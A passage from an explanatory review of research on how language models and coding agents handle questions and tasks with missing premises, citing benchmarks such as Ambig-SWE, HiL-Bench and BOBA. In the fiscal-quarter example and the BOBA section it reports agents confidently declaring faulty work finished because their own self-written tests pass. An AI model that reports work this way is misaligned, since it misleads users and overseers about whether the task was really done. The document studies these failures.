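One suggested cause is training that rewards only a correct final answer. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing can only help. The grading in Project Halo created the same incentive, since Cycorp's program lost marks for listing two possible answers instead of picking one.

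Tong and colleagues' table seems to support this, because the scores of both Qwen models dropped sharply after training on correct answers only. But the researchers had first fine-tuned the Qwen models on their own synthetic data. If that data included incomplete problems, part of the drop could come from the models forgetting what they had just learned. Llama, which did not get this earlier fine-tuning, improved slightly from a very low score.

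*AbstentionBench* has cleaner evidence from Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the copies and found that abstention got worse in the reinforcement learning stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers. This result comes from one small model, and o1's high abstention rate in Fan and colleagues' study suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. What the training rewards probably matters more than the use of reinforcement learning itself.

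Huang and colleagues blame developers' related habit of testing reasoning models almost entirely on solvable problems. A model exposed only to solvable problems can be expected to treat the next one as solvable too. The large effect of a simple warning fits this explanation. Tong and colleagues' results from another experiment also fit it. They varied the share of incomplete problems in a shorter training run for Qwen3-8B. With 10%, 30% and 50% incomplete, the model scored 28, 44 and 53 on their benchmark, while its accuracy on complete school problems fell from 92% to 90% and then 82%.

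These results show that exposure to incomplete problems changes a model's behavior, but how much of the original habit came from the benchmarks is still unknown. The same developers also trained their models on solvable problems, and nobody has separated the two effects.

### Walking to the car wash

Users often want a language model to fill in what their question leaves out. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this in everyday decisions.

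Their starting point was a question that spread online in February 2026. The user wants to get a car cleaned at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that all four assistants the original poster tried answered "walk", and that people discussing the question brought up the frame problem. The answer depends on two unstated premises: the car has to be at the car wash, and walking there leaves it at home. McCarthy could have written both in the notation of his airport example.

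The answer "drive" doesn't prove that a model used those premises, since it may give that answer regardless. So Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions. In the first version of each question, an unstated condition makes the more demanding option right. A small edit then removes that condition, so that the easier option becomes right. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk. Another pair replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. A pair went into the test only if human raters agreed on the right choice in each version.

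The table gives the share of replies that chose the more demanding option. A perfect model would score 100% and 0%. The researchers used the versions of these models available in July 2026.

| | Condition applies | Condition removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

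The human scores are slightly inflated, because the same ratings were used to choose which pairs to keep. The best models still scored close to people on conditions that nobody had entered for them. A hand-coded program would have needed a premise about the weight of couches, another about lamps, and so on for all 100 pairs. However, the models only had to choose between two listed options, which is easier than thinking of the condition while writing advice in their own words.

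The ten models still did worst on conditions like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination. On average, they chose correctly in 73% of replies for these conditions and in at least 92% for every other kind. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time.

Li and colleagues examined more closely seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. They varied the distance to a car wash and to a coffee shop from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. In every model, the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both destinations, and the need for the car only shifted the whole curve toward driving. Six of the models favoured walking at 100 metres and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The premise that the car must be there was one influence among several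 in these models, and a short distance could outweigh it, whereas a rule in a logic program applies at any distance.

Other text in the prompt can outweigh it too. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a set of reasoning instructions, answered "drive" in all 100 trials and mentioned every time that the car had to be there. With the same instructions inside two longer prompts, it answered "drive" in 0 of 20 trials for one prompt and 6 of 20 for the other.

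Li and colleagues asked four models to list the necessary conditions before answering and found no reliable improvement. GPT-5.4 got no better at applying conditions where they held, and it applied them slightly more often where they didn't hold.

### When filling a gap is right

DeepSeek R1 was among the worst models at abstaining when Fan and colleagues removed a number from the question, but the second-best of ten at telling when an unstated condition applied. The two tests may have used different versions of the model, but the results don't conflict. In both tests, the model filled in something plausible that the question had left out. This works when general knowledge determines the missing premise, as it can for an unstated condition, but not when the premise is a removed number.

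The car-wash question also has a missing premise by Fan and colleagues' strict definition, because its text doesn't logically imply "drive". A sensible definition has to count common knowledge among the premises. The car-wash question then has only one answer, and it would be silly to ask the user whether the car needs to be there. Common knowledge still leaves many possible scoring rules for Olivia's contest. It also leaves a range of about 2 to 80 kilograms for the dog's weight, so the dose could be anywhere between 10 and 400 milligrams. Guessing the weight could harm the dog, whereas it is reasonable to assume that the boat in McCarthy's puzzle has oars, because a typical boat does.

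In Reiter's terms, the model applies a default in each case. A default is useful if exceptions are rare or do little harm, and if the program withdraws it when the user mentions an exception. The right-hand column of the table above measures whether the model withdraws the default. The lamp is in the question, but in some replies the model treats it as too heavy to carry.

Researchers can't simply train models to stop supplying unstated premises, because a model that never supplied one would answer like LINC and ask whether Harry is a person. Tong and colleagues' rewards penalize even an assumption that the model states openly. That suits problems with missing point values, but a model that also avoided assumptions in everyday requests would become tiresome. They checked that their trained models could still solve complete mathematics problems, but not whether the models still supplied everyday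 premises. Testing models on the 100 pairs before and after such training would show whether learning not to assume missing values makes them worse at supplying everyday premises.

### Deleted premises and real requests

Deleting a premise is a useful method because researchers have the original problem, so they can be fairly sure that something is missing and what it is. With a real question from a user, they would first have to agree on whether it needed clarification.

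The method may also exaggerate how often models invent facts. Many of the original problems are public, and a model may answer 7 to the question about Olivia's contest because its training data included the version with 5 and 2 points. A question about someone's own living room has no such original. School problems also create an expectation that a solution exists, which requests for advice usually don't.

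Blurring a premise can also produce doubtful items. In one of Tong and colleagues' examples, Jayant originally introduces a man as his wife's father's son, which makes the man his brother-in-law. The altered version calls the man "part of his wife's father's extended family" and asks how he is related to Jayant. A reply that names a broad in-law relationship is true and gives about as much as anyone could work out, but Tong and colleagues describe it as wrongly treating the question as settled.

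In other ways, deletion may make the task too easy. A missing number is easy to notice in a calculation, and the models abstained far more often when the gap was easy to see. Real requests may leave out a purpose, a preference or a fact that the user doesn't realize is relevant. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic gaps may not capture the messier ambiguity of real queries.

The tests also contain a much larger share of incomplete problems than most users would send. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen3-8B that asked for information on 78% of problems with a missing premise. It also asked unnecessarily on 4% of complete problems from one source and 13% from a harder one. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 real requests need clarification and the model asks at the same rates. It would ask for information on about 39 of those 50, but also on about 39 complete requests, or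 about 125 at the higher rate. Users who find that half or more of the questions are unnecessary may stop reading them carefully.

All these scores except those for GRIL are based only on the model's first reply. In an ordinary conversation, a user who reads "assuming 5 points and 2 points" can correct the numbers in the next message, so the assumption does very little harm. It does more harm if the model acts on it before anyone has read it.

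## AI agents on incompletely specified tasks

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file, running a test or asking the user a question, receives the result, and chooses the next action. A coding agent may do this a hundred times before anyone looks at its work. If the request left out a premise, the agent may find it in one of the files. But if it guesses the premise wrong early on, every later step may depend on that guess.

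### A page for the wrong quarter

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report using calendar quarters, when the user meant fiscal quarters. Suppose a company's fiscal year starts on 1 February. On 10 November, a manager asks a coding agent to add a page to the company's sales program that shows revenue for the last quarter. She means August to October, but she doesn't mention the fiscal year because everyone in her office knows when it starts.

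1. The agent opens the program's files and finds a table of orders with their dates.
2. It writes a function that starts the quarters in January, April, July and October, which makes the last quarter July to September.
3. It uses this function for the page's total, for a comparison with the previous quarter, and for a chart.
4. It writes tests. One checks that an order from 30 September counts and an order from 1 October doesn't. All the tests pass.
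5. It reports that the page is finished.

The arithmetic is right, but the months are wrong. The tests couldn't reveal this because they were based on the same guess as the code. If the page is headed "July to September", the manager will probably notice the error. If it is headed "Last quarter", this is a level 1 failure, and she may present the figures to her board.

After step 1, the agent had two chances to avoid the mistake. It could have searched for a settings file that gave the first month of the financial year. If there was none, it could have asked the manager, who could have answered in a few seconds.

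### Shortened bug reports

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much such questions help. They took 500 reports of real software faults that human reviewers had judged complete enough to work from, and had GPT-4o shorten each one, leaving out most of the detail. Coding agents then tried to fix the faults in three settings: with the full report, with the short report and no questions, and with the short report and a simulated user. In the third setting, the prompt required the agent to ask questions, and GPT-4o played the user and answered from the full report.

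All six models fixed more faults when they asked questions than when they had only the short report, by up to 74%. By asking questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The questions were slightly more useful than they would normally be, because the simulated user could tell the agent which files to change, which the original reports didn't always do.

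When the prompt didn't mention questions, the models almost never asked any. In a second experiment, the researchers gave each agent either the full or the short report and let it decide whether to ask. In a neutral prompt, they told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear, and in a stronger one, that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Short report, no question: neutral prompt | Short report, no question: strong prompt | Full report, needless question: neutral prompt | Full report, needless question: strong prompt |
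|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 94% | 30% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 46% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With the strong prompt, Llama asked questions about nearly every report, whether or not it was complete. DeepSeek asked fewer questions when the prompt encouraged them more strongly. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both complete and incomplete reports, so a developer can't assume an instruction that works for one model will work for another. The researchers counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so they may have missed later ones.

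The Claude Sonnet models usually read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per fault and Qwen 3 Coder roughly six, with similar success rates. DeepSeek often asked about details of the code that a person reporting a fault wouldn't know.

The short reports were vaguer than most real ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared them with real reports that reviewers had marked as incomplete, and found that the real reports contained more error messages and code snippets.

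### Longer tasks with missing details

Three groups published harder tests in 2026. *LHAW*, by Pu, Lee and colleagues, has 285 incomplete tasks, made by removing details from office tasks, tasks with online tools, and code repairs. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, has 300 coding and database tasks, each with three to five gaps put in. *SWE-Clar*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, has 100 programming tasks built from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent first questions a simulated client and then has to write the program without further help.

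| Test and model | Details missing, no questions | Details missing, questions allowed | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| LHAW, online tools, Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 100% |
| LHAW, online tools, GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 100% |
| HiL-Bench, databases, Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0 | 39% | 91% |
| HiL-Bench, code, Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0 | 9% | 69% |
| HiL-Bench, code, GPT-5.4 | near 0 | 1% | 67% |
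| SWE-Clar, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| SWE-Clar, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

In LHAW and HiL-Bench, a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

Some of these numbers follow from how the researchers chose the tasks. Both LHAW models score 100% with full information because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that these models could solve. Trinh and colleagues rejected any task that agents could solve more than 5% of the time without asking questions. The table therefore can't be used to estimate how often missing details spoil real work. In every row, the agents recovered part of the loss by asking questions, but none recovered all of it.

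The agents did much better in SWE-Clar than on HiL-Bench's coding tasks, probably because SWE-Clar gave them more help with asking questions. SWE-Clar's instructions required them to clarify important details such as the program's inputs and outputs, and the client answered broad questions. HiL-Bench left the agent to decide when to ask. If a question didn't match one of the planted gaps, the only reply was "irrelevant question".

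Many of HiL-Bench's gaps also become visible only once the agent starts working. One task is to count the "quick pit stops" in a racing database, but nothing defines how short a quick stop is. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the data, but only 11% when it had just the description. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will miss most of these gaps.

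The newest models did better. When they could ask questions, GPT-6 Astra completed 67% of the SWE-Clar tasks and Claude Opus 5 completed 63%. Li and colleagues didn't test these two models without questions or with full requirements, so we can't tell how many of their failures came from missing information. The score of about 5% without questions may also be too low. The missing details include the program's input format, so a program that did everything the client wanted could fail the tests by expecting a different one.

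Pu and colleagues found that vague wording could be harder for agents than a deletion. When a request said "the file" or "an appropriate color" instead of naming one, agents often made a confident wrong assumption, while a complete deletion sometimes led them to ask. The researchers discarded any task that had become a different, complete task, as when "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" was shortened to "Find me all users". Nothing in the shorter version shows that a restriction is missing, just as nothing would if the condition "bacterial" were deleted from the penicillin rule. Excluding such tasks made sense in a test of whether agents ask for missing information, but real users can leave out a restriction too, and an agent has almost no chance of noticing.

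### When several facts are missing

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies problems that lack one to four facts. It distinguishes these underspecified problems from ambiguous ones, which it doesn't study. Pu and colleagues explain that an ambiguous request has several valid readings, each with its own complete answer, while an underspecified request lacks information the task requires. The distinction isn't always clear. The manager's request is ambiguous because "quarter" has two meanings, and underspecified because it doesn't include the start of the financial year.

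For each problem, Huang and colleagues define k as the smallest number of additional facts that is always enough to settle the answer. Suppose an animal can swim and is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers always identifies it, but no two of these facts always do, so k is 3. Sometimes one fact is enough. If the animal has gills, it must be the shark.

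The researchers built 5,251 problems from school mathematics, logic puzzles, gene regulation, medical guidelines and the game Twenty Questions. In most of the problems, the model picks one fact at a time from a list, receives its value, and decides whether to continue or answer. They recorded separately whether the facts the model had collected determined the answer and whether the model's answer was right.

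On the logic puzzles, models almost always recognized that something was missing, answering "none" in only 0.6% of cases when asked how many facts they needed. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked exactly the right set more than 40% of the time in these cases, and telling the models the number helped only a little. The models solved the puzzles when the researchers supplied the missing facts, so the difficulty was working out what to ask.

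A bad first question did little harm if the model kept asking. For 12 of 14 models, conversations in which only the second question was useful ended with enough information nearly as often as those that started well, within 5 percentage points. Stopping early was a bigger problem. On the medical problems, models that asked questions in the wrong order also gave fewer right answers, even if they eventually had all the facts. Order matters there because one answer can determine which question to ask next. For example, a doctor needs to know whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic before choosing an examination.

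The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and newer ones may do better. In most of the problems, someone had listed every fact that could matter, and the manager's agent would not have such a list. Huang and colleagues left the study of missing rules for later research, so their results provide little evidence about gaps like the missing allergy rule in Ben's case.

### Requirements that nobody wrote in the prompt

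When developers build a product on a language model, the prompt they write with its standing instructions always leaves things out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens to the omitted requirements. The researchers collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of these requirements, and the researchers checked the output against all 20.

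In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was 71% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, and 23% for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning travellers about the weather. Defaults therefore covered the ordinary case better than the exceptions, as in SIR, where every boy had ten fingers unless a user said otherwise.

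The defaults also changed between versions of a model. After an update, compliance with 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20 percentage points, almost twice the share for stated ones. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o between May and August 2024, it was 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. A developer whose product had met that requirement by luck would have received worse output without changing anything.

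Stating every requirement in the prompt made the models less reliable. They met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met each one 85.0% of the time on average, so a typical answer broke about three. Some requirements conflicted, such as making the text easy to skim and using a format that made skimming harder. But the models also met many requirements less often when there was no obvious conflict, and they seemed to lose track of some instructions when there were many. These models are from 2024, and current ones can probably follow longer lists.

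Yang and colleagues then let a search program choose which requirements to state, leaving out those the model already met. This improved the results by 3.8% on average and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. The method needs a full list of requirements and a test for each, so, as in the qualification problem, it can't help with a requirement nobody has thought of.

### When a question is worth asking

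Questions interrupt people, and some are useless. *HiL-Bench* scores an agent's questions by combining the share of gaps it asked about with the share of its questions that concerned a gap. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores 14.5%, because 46 of the questions did not concern a gap.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that use websites on behalf of simulated users. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 24% concerned something the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with the task. Even a relevant question can get an unusable answer. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024.

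Pu and colleagues tested how the expected burden of asking a question affects an agent. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 how available the user was and counted its questions over 300 attempts. The gain is the increase, in percentage points, in the share of steps completed compared with when the agent could not ask.

| What the prompt said about the user | Questions | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |
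| Busy with other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |

Telling the agent that the user was waiting led to 80 more questions than saying nothing, but improved performance by only 2.3 points. Telling it that the user was very busy led to 62 fewer questions and lowered performance by 6.6 points. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the user and the task.

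The timing of an answer matters too. Gulati and colleagues write C(t) for the share of an agent's first t actions that depend on the missing information, and V(t) for the value of learning it at that point. They propose that

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)).

If 24 of the first 30 actions depend on what "quarter" means, at most a fifth of the value is left. The formula assumes that nobody can undo those actions. This assumption is too pessimistic for the manager's page, where a correction would only change one function and a few tests. The assumption would be more accurate if the agent had already emailed the figures to investors.

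They tested the idea by turning off the agent's ability to ask questions and supplying the missing detail at a fixed point. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on tasks of 6 to 20 actions with online tools.

| When the agent received the detail | Goal was missing | Data source was missing |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
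| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that doesn't know the goal should evidently ask almost immediately. The groups are small, so differences of a few points mean little. According to the abstract, any clarification after the halfway point is worse than none. But in the paper's code repair results, agents that received a missing rule 90% of the way through succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for those that never received it. However, some of those repairs took only one action, so for them the 90% point was the same as the start.

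When allowed to ask questions, GPT-5.2 did so in 52 of 100 sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 sessions, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When the missing information was the goal, these questions came too late to help much.

Dong, Hu and colleagues propose in *Value of Information* (2026) that an agent should ask a question when the expected benefit is greater than the effort for the user. Suppose the manager's agent estimates a 30% chance that she means fiscal quarters, and a wrong guess would waste an hour. Guessing would then waste 18 minutes on average, so a two-minute question is worthwhile. If the chance were 1%, guessing would waste 36 seconds on average, and the agent should proceed without asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes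 a system that calculates this kind of trade-off. In one test, it satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It even did about 6 points better than a system that always asked.

McCarthy's objection to probabilities applies here, because the agent can do this calculation only if it has thought of fiscal quarters.

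Developers have already given agents ways to ask users questions. Claude Code has a tool for this, and Codex and Cursor have interactive modes, but Trinh and colleagues observe that agents rarely use these at the right time. Developers can also write instructions about asking. Yang and colleagues print a travel adviser's prompt with instructions to ask about interests and dietary restrictions and to clarify "any ambiguous preferences". The prompt doesn't mention visas, and a visa isn't a preference, so a model could follow these instructions exactly and still send someone to a country that won't let them in.

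*RealSWE* (2026) recommends that users describe how the program should behave when they want a fault fixed, and explain why they want a new feature when they request one. If the manager had followed the second suggestion and written that the page was for the board's review of the financial year, it would have helped her agent.

### Missing instructions and broken ones

The manager could have received the wrong months for other reasons:

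- The start of the financial year was in a settings file, but the agent never opened it.
- She wrote "August to October" in her request, and the agent used July to September anyway.

If the month was in a file, the premise was available but the agent failed to find it, as the Advice Taker might miss a driving rule stored under the wrong heading in its memory. If she had stated the months, no premise was missing, and repeating them might not help. The same distinction applies to prohibitions. Suppose the agent deletes old orders to make the page load faster. It lacked a constraint if nobody had told it to keep them, but broke one if its prompt said never to delete orders. The damage is the same either way, so an investigator needs the prompt and a record of what the agent read to tell which happened.

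An agent's failure to meet a requirement is evidence about missing premises only if nobody told the agent about that requirement, so some of the failures in the studies above don't count. GPT-4o broke about three of 19 requirements even though all 19 were in its prompt. SWE-Clar tested separately whether each agent could explain a requirement and whether its program met it. Of the requirements that the client had fully disclosed by the end of the conversation, agents still explained 3 to 6% wrongly, depending on the model. For 6 to 8% of all requirements, the agent explained the requirement correctly but its program failed the tests for it.

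Agents can build on their own mistakes even when the instructions are complete. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents series of 20 requests, each building on the code from the one before. Several models had checked every request against its hidden tests to make sure it left out nothing important. On average, the agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% of the series. They usually reported a faulty change as finished because their own tests passed, and the next request then failed about twice as often. Telling the agents that a change had failed and giving them one chance to repair it raised the share of completed series to 59%.

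From the outside, such a series looks like the manager's page, with an early error, passing tests and a confident report. To measure how much a missing premise contributed, researchers have to run the same agent with the premise restored. GPT-5.6 Luna failed 51 of the 100 SWE-Clar tasks when it could ask questions and 25 when it had the full requirements from the start, so about half of its failures would probably have happened even with the full requirements.
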